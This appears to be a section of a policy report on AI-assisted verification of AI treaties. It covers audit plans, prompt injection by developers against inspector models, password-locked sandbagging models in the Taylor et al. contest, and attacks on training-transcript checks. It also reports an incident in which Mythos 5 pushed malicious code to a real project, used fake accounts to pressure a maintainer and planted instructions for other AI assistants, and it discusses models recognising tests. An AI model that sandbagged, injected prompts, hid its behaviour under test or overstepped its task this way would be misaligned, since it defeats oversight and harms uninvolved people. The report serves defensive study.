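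A second inspector can reduce the share of false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes, and only cases that both flag count, about 77 percent of the remaining alarms are real. However, the pair misses about two of the ten violations, while the first inspector alone missed one. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake about the same file, in which case the second check adds little.

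How likely an alarm is to be right also depends on why the verifier looked. If other intelligence had already raised the chance of a violation to 20 percent, the original inspector's alarm would be right about 82 percent of the time. An alarm from a routine check is therefore a reason to look more closely, but accusing a government on that basis alone would be reckless. In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research group Forethought similarly expects confidential AI auditors to need very high reliability. It also suggests that when AI oversees public institutions, those accused could submit further evidence to the system.

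### Agreeing on the questions and the appeals

Some of the instability in the 21-codebase test may have arisen because the verifier's agent made up its narrow questions as it went along, so two audits of the same code could follow different paths. *Auditor in a box: tools for third party auditing*, a 2026 post with a working prototype, fixes the procedure in advance. Both sides sign a *plan* that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted outputs. A step can be a short program, which both sides approve word for word, or a prompt to a named open model. The secure hardware then runs only that plan.

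In the prototype's main example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The first step checks that the company's question falls within the agreed scope. The second sorts the chats. The last steps remove personal details, suppress any group smaller than three and release only the totals. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a related conference paper, uses the same arrangement to let a company monitor its customers' chats while evaluating only the questions in the plan. The post extends the arrangement to encrypted usage logs.

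To check a developer, the plan might have a named model check whether the committed training code loads any dataset missing from the declaration, and a short program then release only "yes" or "no". Because ordinary code controls the output, one run can reveal at most one bit, whatever the model does. The post describes a hypothetical human evaluator who works inside a company, decides which questions are worth asking and turns each into an automatic check that reports perhaps one bit a week. The evaluator returns occasionally to make sure the checks are still connected to the systems the company really uses.

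A fixed plan makes the audit repeatable and lets the developer's lawyers and engineers read every question beforehand. But it prevents the inspector from following unexpected leads, which an improvising inspector does well.

The appeals procedure is based on the idea that some fact exists to disprove any false alarm. The developer has a set time to produce that fact in one of two ways. It can propose a small correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling, that makes the alarm disappear. Or it can propose a further question, for example to show that a suspicious name in a file belongs to an internal product. The secure hardware evaluates the correction or question under a signed plan. A public ledger records every appeal, including failed ones, so others can see if a developer tries one edit after another until the alarm stops. The post concludes that it is acceptable for the inspector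 to be oversensitive, because appeals will correct the false alarms.

Relying on appeals to correct false alarms is too optimistic for a treaty. With 50 false alarms for every nine real ones, an honest developer would spend much of its time appealing, and some appeals would require it to disclose the secrets the arrangement is meant to protect. If the developer appeals by submitting a corrected file, that file will no longer match the hash it handed over as a commitment, so the inspector would have to compare both versions and judge whether the correction was innocent. If the same model judges the alarm and the appeal, it may repeat its mistake. Having a different model review the original file looks sounder.

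The prototype runs in real secure hardware, which Rowstron's did not. But visitors to the demonstration can sign in as both parties and see each other's data, and no determined opponent has yet tried to break it. A reader of the post objected that tampering is easy because the parties submit the data themselves, and proposed connecting the box to the data centre so that it could query the data itself. *Crypto x AI* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out a limit of such systems in general that would still apply: secure hardware can show which source the data came from but not whether the source is accurate. Forethought proposes that the auditor report separately on how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort its findings. Rowstron's inspector can report such problems only as "unsure" or "error", which tells the verifier little about the reason.

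### Files that try to sway the inspector

The developer can place text in its files to influence the inspector's verdict, an attack known as *indirect prompt injection*. The inspector cannot avoid such text because it has to read the files to judge them.

To deter a developer from planting text that misleads the inspector, Rowstron relies mainly on the evidence the text leaves. The developer has to plant the text before computing the corpus hash, so it cannot adapt the text to the questions. If the inspector reads the file, the text enters the signed transcript, so a developer that gets a clean verdict this way has also signed a record of its fraud. This deters only a developer that expects someone to check. The verifier cannot open the transcript, so the agreement would have to entitle it to demand the transcript when it suspects fraud, or to run a newer inspector on the same committed files.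 Rowstron also suggests asking the inspector whether the files contain such text. This is worth asking, but an inspector already misled by the text may not answer correctly.

The inspector is an open model, so a developer can practise fooling its own copy, and *Auditor in a box* adds two defences against this. The first is to name several models in the plan and draw one at random when the audit starts. If the planted text works on two models out of five, it has a 40 percent chance of success. The second, proposed by the reader mentioned above, is a majority vote of five models from five countries, so the developer would have to fool at least three. The vote also protects the developer, because a single model built by a hostile party could use false alarms as a code to pass secrets out. How much either defence helps depends on how different the models are, and models trained on much the same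 text may share weaknesses.

The second defence lets each side put its own secret filter in front of the model to look for planted text. Because each filter is secret, the other side cannot practise getting past it, as with the hidden tests of Schnabl and colleagues. Under the plan, the filters can only read the files and output a few bits. Each filter will add some false alarms.

None of these measures makes the model itself resistant, which fits the advice of Allen and colleagues. They expect defences inside AI models to prove inadequate as agents gain more access, and they look to the surrounding system for stronger assurance. An inspector's clean verdict on files from a hostile developer therefore deserves less confidence than the same verdict on the 21 public codebases, whose owners had no reason to deceive anyone.

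### Factual and evaluative questions

A question is factual, for an inspector, if both sides can agree beforehand on what in the files would settle it. Whether code is of "production quality" fails that test, since programmers disagree about it too. The question about cryptography requires several judgements, although it sounds factual. For NanoFlow, a system for running language models, one audit answered "no" and the other "yes". Gemini CLI found no cryptography there, only the ordinary random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words. The question about completeness combined three questions. In several cases the code looked complete but showed no sign of testing, so the answer depended on which part the auditing system gave more weight.

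Better drafting can turn some of these questions into factual ones. "Has the developer tested this adequately?" might become "Is there a log of a test run completed after the last change to the code?" The inspector could compile code instead of asking whether it would compile, and Rowstron suggests letting the inspector run the developer's code inside secure hardware. Other questions will stay evaluative, such as whether safeguards were proportionate to a model's risks. For those, an inspector can gather the evidence and leave the judgement to people. If the inspector has to answer, the plan could require several runs and an answer of "unsure" when their results differ.

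Among factual questions, an inspector can confirm that something is present much more easily than that it is absent. One file can prove that the code contains a certain safeguard, but to show that the code contains no forbidden component, the inspector would have to read everything. It can make only 50 requests per question, so it depends on the search tool, which the developer's own agent operates. Rowstron notes that the inspector can detect that the developer hid a file from the search results if it later opens that file. This helps against planted text, which works only if the inspector reads it, but a developer with a forbidden component wants the inspector never to open the file. The inspector should therefore also open files drawn at random from the hashed list, which the developer cannot shorten once the audit has begun.

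## Re-running capability evaluations on the developer's model

A treaty could directly limit what AI models can do, for instance by forbidding any model that scores 50 percent or more on a test of breaking into computer networks. An inspector has to run the model to check such a rule, because reading code is not enough. The check takes roughly six steps.

1. The developer fixes the checkpoint by handing over a hash of its weights. Whether it uses the same checkpoint in its own work needs a separate check.
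2. The verifier draws test items at random from a large pool that the developer has never seen. It waits until it has the hash, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model on the answers, or train it to get exactly those questions wrong.
3. Both sides agree which tools the model may use, how long it may think, how many attempts it gets and what the inspector may do to improve its performance.
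4. The inspector runs the model on every item.
5. A program compares the answers with a key, or a second model grades them.
6. The inspector reports pass, fail or inconclusive, together with the hashes of the weights and of the test.

The treaty's scoring rules also need careful drafting. Schnabl and colleagues tested their compressed copy of Llama 3.1 on general knowledge and reported a score of 51.4 percent, counting as wrong any badly formatted answer that the scoring program could not read. Excluding those answers, the score was 57.4 percent. A limit of 55 percent would have allowed the model under the first scoring rule and forbidden it under the second.

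### How many questions a verdict needs

Suppose the rule is "must score below 50 percent" and the model gets 92 of 200 items right, which is 46 percent. Another 200 items from the same pool would have given a slightly different score. What matters is the model's true score, the one it would get on the whole pool. If x is the measured score and n the number of items, the highest true score that is still plausible is about

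x + 1.645 × √(x(1 − x)/n)

The factor 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, so the true score lies above this bound in only about one test in twenty. If the model scores 46 percent on 200 items, the bound is 51.8 percent, and the inspector has not shown that the model is under the limit. With the same score on 1,000 items, the bound falls to 48.6 percent, and the inspector can report a pass. At that score, the inspector needs about 420 items to report a pass.

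The treaty has to state whether the measured score or the upper bound must be below 50 percent. The choice decides who bears the risk of an unlucky draw:

| True score | 200 items: chance that the score is below 50% | 200 items: chance that the bound is below 50% | 1,000 items: chance that the score is below 50% | 1,000 items: chance that the bound is below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (permitted) | 86% | 31% | 99% | 82% |
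| 50% (just forbidden) | 47% | 5% | 49% | 5% |
| 53% (forbidden) | 18% | 0.7% | 3% | 0.02% |

Suppose the limit is 50 percent and the test has 200 items. If the inspector looks only at the measured score, a forbidden model whose true score is 53 percent passes almost one time in five. If the upper confidence bound must also be below the limit, an honest developer whose model has a true score of 46 percent fails about seven times in ten. A longer test makes both errors less likely, but it needs more items, which are easy enough to get for multiple-choice questions and hard to get for tasks that take hours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a set of hacking puzzles, only 78 of which worked without internet access. An inspector could conclude that a model was below 50 percent on those 78 puzzles only if it solved no more than 31 (40 percent).

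These figures assume one test per checkpoint. A developer whose model is exactly at the limit and who may request twenty tests has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. This is the problem of selective disclosure that Imamura describes for code audits. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. A thousand questions about fifty documents give the inspector less information than a thousand unrelated questions.

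### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If a model scores 54 percent on 1,000 fresh items, it can do at least about half of them, and no later experiment will change that. A score of 46 percent shows only that the model did poorly with these prompts, these tools and this much time to think. The formula accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that someone else would have got a higher score from the same weights. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*.

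Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that effort can matter. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026, but Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it did so only on a setup adapted to the company's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

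ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the setups for the model's predecessor. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when a game runs long. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
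|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

An inspector enforcing a 50 percent limit would have cleared GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup at medium effort, where it scored 11 points below the limit, but the model scored 98.4 percent on the other setup at the same effort. Choosing the weaker test would not have saved money either. The lowest-scoring run in the table was also the most expensive, because the model needed more moves to finish a game when it reasoned less.

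In July, OpenAI had found the two settings that matter while trying to understand why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public table had got past the first level. With the settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

OpenAI looked for a better setting because it wanted a higher score, but a developer under a capability limit wants a lower one and has a strong reason not to disclose any such setting its engineers know of. Privileged access helps most here, because the inspector can read the developer's own test scripts, product settings and internal results, then run the model on the best setup it finds. If the developer's internal scores are far above the inspector's, the inspector's setup is too weak. A developer can leave its best scripts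 out of the declaration, but it will find it awkward to do without them in daily work.

### Models trained to fail

A developer that wants to keep a forbidden model can also train it to do badly on tests. This is a form of *sandbagging*, which means scoring below one's real ability, whether the developer or the model intends it. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a contest to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging.

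A red team of three or four people chose the tests and prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability (sandbagged). A blue team of similar size received the weights and test results and had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging on each test. It did not know how many of the models were sandbagging. It also had a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, that it knew to be honest. A referee enforced the rules.

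The red team made its sandbaggers by *password-locking*, which meant training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate the small Llama's answers unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could then use the password to prove to the referee that the ability was still there. The password for the model named Cedar was a string of rarely used symbols. Oak's was the indentation of the text that lists the available tools. Oak did worse on hacking puzzles with the usual four spaces and recovered with two.

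The blue team worked for 160 person-hours without permission to train the models and then for 80 hours with it. The percentages give its final belief that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What the red team had made | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
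| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages at random | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest, a copy of the small Llama with idle layers added | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

In the first phase, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It was almost certain that Yew was cheating because Yew looked too large to be so weak, but Yew gave the same answers as the model the team was using as its honest baseline.

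Most of the errors came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because a weaker model makes the same ones, while the honest models looked odd because the red team had given them odd habits. An AI agent that the blue team used to read transcripts wrongly accused Baobab, partly because its accuracy of 49.9 percent seemed too close to half to be an accident. An AI inspector could easily make the same kind of mistake. The team also tried prompts as irrelevant as Bible verses, but unrelated prompts could raise an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

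*Probes* did somewhat better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, and the blue team trained its probes to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, so the blue team did not trust them enough to change its verdict. Probes would probably do worse under a treaty. Earlier research had shown that models can be trained successfully against probes. The rules forbade the red team from doing this, but nobody would enforce such a rule on a state that wanted to cheat.

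Fine-tuning was by far the most useful method. The blue team took a single correct solution to a test item, written by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version that scored best. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking puzzles, which is why Oak went undetected. When the two teams tried it together afterwards, Oak's score on the puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points.

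The solution used for training had to come from the same kind of task as the one being tested. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar, which sandbagged almost everywhere, but did not reliably expose a model that hid only one ability. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either. Fine-tuning also improved some honest models, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. The blue team continued to suspect it of sandbagging.

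That last problem is serious for anyone trying to show that a developer cheated, but enforcing a capability limit doesn't require showing that. The rule can require the model to score below 50 percent even after the inspector has fine-tuned it on, for example, sixteen worked solutions. The inspector then reports that score and doesn't have to decide whether the first, lower score was deceptive. Honest developers would have to keep their models far enough below the limit to allow for gains like Baobab's. They would also have to let a rival's program alter a copy of their weights, which is more access than most evaluators get today.

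Testing for a dangerous ability this way requires dangerous material. To bring out a hidden ability to attack power stations, the inspector needs at least one correct worked example of such an attack and has to give it to a model in the other side's building. A harmless task that resembles the dangerous one might work instead, but judging by Oak, the resemblance would have to be close.

Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, five of them from an easier trial round, and a single blue team are not enough to estimate a detection rate. They also suspect that password-locked models are easier to unlock than models that sandbag through their own reasoning. An AI inspector would at least have more time. A few people could not train every model on every test in eighty hours, but a program can do that sort of work overnight.

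### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary work can behave differently in the test without needing a password. Some of the best evidence on this comes from an accident at AISI. In July 2026 the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a task that asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out the most a model could do. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

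Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

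The institute then built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack somebody who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code, and what mostly stopped it in the other runs, judging by its written reasoning:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
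|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also far more often raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or had become better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation deserves more weight.

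The two zeros in the table have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack to be wrong, possibly influenced by a suspicion that it was being tested. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it could not work out how to carry out the attack. Both would have passed a rule that required "no attacks in 100 trials", but a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might manage the attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model often ran out of room for its working notes before finishing.

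The study measured behaviour, but capability tests face the same problem. A model that recognises a capability test can withhold its best answers, just as it can withhold an attack when it recognises a test of its behaviour. In both cases, the inspector should doubt a result that makes the model look safe. AISI similarly advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model remarks that its surroundings are simulated.

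Inspectors need to test the model as well as interview it, because what it says about an action can differ from what it does. The researchers took the notes that Mythos 5 made before the real attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they questioned the model, it increasingly agreed that an attack would harm somebody and was outside the task. When they let it continue working, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

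An inspector with access to the model's reasoning can count how often the model mentions a test and give less weight to clean results when the count is high, but the count will be too low. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a test unprompted, but when the researchers asked what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified it at least partly as a test of conduct. Other models mention tests more readily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

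More realistic tests would help, but realism conflicts with safety. Open internet access made the July tests realistic, but it also let Mythos 5 reach real people. AISI no longer provides that access by default in its cyber tests. A simulated internet is safer, but models can more easily tell that it is fake. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A treaty inspector has the developer's usage records, which AISI lacked, and could use them to build test items from real tasks the model has already handled, with the dangerous question placed among them. Nobody knows how long that would work against models that keep getting better at spotting tests.

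### Testing without exposing the weights or the questions

Fine-tuning and repeated runs require close access to the weights. Secure hardware like that of Schnabl and colleagues can give a test program this access without showing the weights to a rival. Most of the extra cost of their system comes from not using graphics processors. The protection itself roughly doubles the price, from $2.61 to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens on the same ordinary processors. At the prototype's speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 500-token answers would take about three days and cost $29.

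That is cheap for a treaty, but the model was small. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025, secure graphics processors could not yet work together on a single model, which ruled out any model too big for one processor. They suggest running the same test on secure hardware from several manufacturers, so that each side can rely on the make it trusts, but a flaw in any one make would expose the weights and the questions.

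Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting the hardware. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's score without revealing its weights. The procedure resembles the one at the start of this section:

1. The evaluator chooses what to measure and the range of acceptable results. The usual measure is how much probability the model gives to the correct next token, but it can also be a score for fairness or safety.
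2. The developer fixes the model's architecture and commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the evaluator choose the test texts and send them over.
4. The developer runs the committed model on those texts and computes the result, together with a proof that this model gives this result.
5. The evaluator checks the proof and accepts if the result is in range.

A developer who lies about the result has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. The times below are for texts of 512 tokens, with one graphics processor producing the proof and an ordinary processor checking it:

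| Step | Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 41 to 59 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Checking the proof | Under half a second | Under half a second |

Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once per checkpoint. Liang and colleagues calculated the times by measuring each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers and adding the results. They have not yet timed the whole procedure on a real model. If the totals are right, proving 1,000 answers of 512 tokens each from the larger model would take about a day and a half.

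The scheme is a poor fit for capability limits for two reasons. First, the developer has to see the test texts to produce the proof, so the verifier needs new ones every time. Second, the proof covers only the exact weights the developer committed to. A developer could commit to a locked model like Cedar, and the proof would correctly certify its low score. To rule this out, the inspector would have to fine-tune the model and prove that the fine-tuning was genuine. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A leading language model is tens of thousands of times larger.

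To check that a model stays within a capability limit, secure hardware is the better choice despite its weaknesses, because the inspector can train and probe the model inside it. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to showing that a model is at least as capable as its developer says.

### Certifying a minimum and a maximum

A state might need to prove that a model meets a minimum level of capability if it had promised its partners access to a model of a certain quality. Here the developer wants the model to do well and will supply the best setup itself, so the verifier mainly has to guard against an inflated score. The questions may have leaked, or a person or a stronger model may be secretly answering them. The test may also reward something other than the ability it is named after. In the sandbagging contest, models that had seen one winning game of tic-tac-toe won or drew nearly every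 time afterward, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the game. An inspector can rule out most of these problems with fresh test items, an isolated machine and a committed checkpoint. The remaining uncertainty is mainly sampling error, which the two sides can make as small as they like by adding items. For tests with checkable answers, a certified minimum would be among the most dependable verdicts an AI inspector could give.

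To check a claim that a model scores no higher than a given maximum, the inspector can certify only that it failed to get a higher score by a certain date, with stated tools, training and money. The strength of that evidence depends on the task. For questions with short answers, where the inspector can fine-tune on closely matching examples, the contest results are encouraging because this method recovered the hidden capabilities of both sandbagging models. For long tasks with tools, two settings that the inspector doesn't know about can together raise the score by about 60 points, as they did for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, and no sensible safety margin is that large. If the inspector isn't allowed to fine-tune the model, a low score proves very little when the developer has a motive to cheat.

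A certified maximum also goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings around the model. An inspector would therefore have to repeat its test whenever somebody finds a better way to use similar models, even if the developer has not changed the weights.

A verifier can measure how good its inspector is by locking models itself, as the red team did, and checking whether the inspector recovers the hidden ability. If the inspector succeeds with 59 models out of 59, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that the inspector would miss fewer than one in twenty models locked in similar ways. Both sides could run such trials before a treaty took effect, each using models that the other had locked. They could start with the locked models that Taylor and colleagues have published.

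## Checking what a model was trained on

A capability test can miss an ability that nobody managed to bring out, so a treaty might also restrict what a model learns. There is some evidence that this works. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing texts on dual-use biology (research that could also help someone make a weapon). They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the method that exposed the sandbagging models in AISI's contest. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

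To enforce a rule about training data, the inspector has to find out what the declared dataset contains, whether the developer trained the model on it, and whether the developer also used any other data.

### Reading the declared dataset

O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens. A language model went through 15,231 papers on dangerous topics and extracted technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, and 6,178 terms remained after a second check. A program then searched every document and kept any with fewer than two of these terms. In the fuller version of the filter, the remaining 8 percent went to a small AI classifier, which scored how likely each document was to be dangerous. This version used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

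On test sets, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but that figure may not hold under a treaty. Most of the dangerous documents were scientific papers or machine-written lectures, exams and articles based on them. The ones from the open web were in the test because the list had already flagged them, so it could not have missed any. Nobody knows how much dangerous material the list misses on ordinary websites.

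The list also flags many harmless documents. Between 44 and 58 percent of its flags were correct on the test sets, but the real corpus contains a smaller share of dangerous documents. A larger language model classified only about 11 percent of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as dangerous. At that rate, about 4 million of the 35 million flagged documents in the corpus would be dangerous.

An AI inspector could read all the training data instead of searching it for keywords. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token, compared with six to train on it. For the model from the first section, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, an inspector with 8 billion parameters could read the whole dataset using about 0.7 percent of the training computation. Errors and disguised data are therefore bigger problems than the computation needed for reading.

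A developer that expects an inspection can disguise forbidden material, for example by encoding biological sequences so that they look like something else. Baker and colleagues suggest several checks. The inspector can compare the statistics of the tokens with those of normal text, or test whether a reference model predicts the data as well as it predicts ordinary writing. Encoded text would probably stand out in both checks. The inspector can also ask the developer to trace a random sample of documents to a public dataset or an outside supplier. Tracing is weaker if somebody planted the material in the public dataset beforehand, so Baker and colleagues consider requiring datasets old enough to make this impractical.

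A carefully drafted treaty could remove some of the judgement by prescribing the strictest filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested, which deleted every document the keyword list flagged, without further review. With that filter, the model's average score on tests of hazardous biology fell from 39.7 to 29.9 percent, while its average on general tests hardly changed (56.1 percent before, 55.5 percent after). The inspector would run the same search on the committed files with ordinary software and get an exact answer, and the AI reader would only have to look for disguised text.

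### Replaying parts of the training run

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it goes back to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who wanted a model's owner to be able to prove that it had done the work of training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to agreements between states. He proposed that the developer keep a *training transcript*, which consists of the settings, the data in the order of use, and a series of checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then worked out tests for such a transcript. Together, their proposals give roughly this procedure:

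1. Before training, the developer hands over hashes of the dataset, the code and the settings. A public formula turns the dataset's hashes into a *seed*, a number that determines the model's random initial weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hands over its hash.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, partly at random and partly because cheaper tests have made them look suspicious.
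4. In a secure environment, a program loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, Wᵢ₋₁, and trains it on the data declared for that segment.
5. The program compares the weights it obtains, Ŵᵢ, with the next checkpoint that the developer reported, Wᵢ.
6. The AI inspector reads the data from the same committed files and judges whether they comply with the rule.

The comparison in step 5 passes if

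‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is the gap between the replay and the developer's report. The bottom is the average distance the weights travelled during the segment. If ε is 0.05, the replay may miss the reported checkpoint by up to 5 percent of that distance.

Step 1 is there to stop a developer from inventing a harmless history for a forbidden model. Without it, the developer could pass off weights close to the final ones as a random start, or construct data that push the weights where it wants them. The seed prevents this because it depends on every document:

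s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a short number chosen by the developer. Changing one letter in one document changes s, which changes the initial weights and the order of all the data, so the developer cannot know what the weights will be when the model reaches a particular document.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that the verifier could apply to every segment. They found that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure

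M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

where *loss* is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest transcript, M jumps at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing d. Testing 1 percent of the documents in this way costs about 1.3 percent as much as the training run.

An inspector can also use the jumps to estimate the most declared data the developer could have skipped. Suppose 10 percent of the held-out texts have jumps below a certain mark. If the developer had skipped a whole segment, about 10 percent of the texts in that segment would fall below the mark too. If only 3 percent do, the developer skipped at most about 30 percent of the segment.

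Choi and colleagues tried four ways of cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

| What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the transcripts of two different runs | The weights change abruptly, and the later model shows no memory of texts from before the join |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | M does not jump where it should |
| Declares texts that it never used | Too many of them look like held-out texts |
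| Trains on extra texts that it does not declare | A replay ends at different weights |

The memory test does not help with undeclared texts, because the inspector does not have them. Adding a lot of undeclared data to one segment makes the weights move unusually far, so the inspector knows which segment to replay. But the developer can suppress this signal by leaving out some of the declared data at the same time. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

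Other researchers have built false transcripts that passed earlier versions of these checks. The seed and the memory test counter the attacks known in 2023, but nobody has proved that they would stop new ones. Baker and colleagues list further conditions that a transcript could be required to meet, but say it is unclear which would be enough. They also note that few experiments have tested these methods.

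Baker and colleagues describe an attack that uses the training code. A developer could hide finished weights in the data and write code that copies them into the model instead of training it. A replay would run the same code and reproduce the reported checkpoint exactly. To prevent this, they would require the code to follow the standard structure of training, with separate functions for the loss, its gradient and the weight update. The verifier could then substitute its own gradient function and check that the result stays the same. An AI inspector would still have to read the remaining code, and in the tests described earlier, AI readers were worst at finding undeclared code.

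Reinforcement learning is a larger gap. The model generates much of its training material during training, so the developer cannot commit to the data or their order in advance, and the method of Choi and colleagues does not apply.

### Rounding errors and exact replay

An honest replay rarely reproduces the original weights exactly, because computers round their results and chips add numbers in different orders. With three digits of precision, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can produce different numbers if it schedules the work differently. The tolerance ε must allow for these differences, and a dishonest developer can try to hide a small change inside it. *OVIG* (2026) also allows for the drift that an honest replay on other hardware would show, but it compares gradients, which reveal more than the distance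 between two checkpoints.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the noise altogether. Their employer, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every sum in the same order on any supported chip. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published a hash for each of the roughly 81,000 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia graphics processor, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get the same hash. This would be valuable for a treaty because each side could replay the other's training on chips it trusts.

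Exact training took about five times as long as well-optimised ordinary training. Hashing added about six seconds per step, but Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of that delay. Checking every step means repeating the whole run. They want to divide that work among many volunteers, which is impossible for a secret model in a state laboratory.

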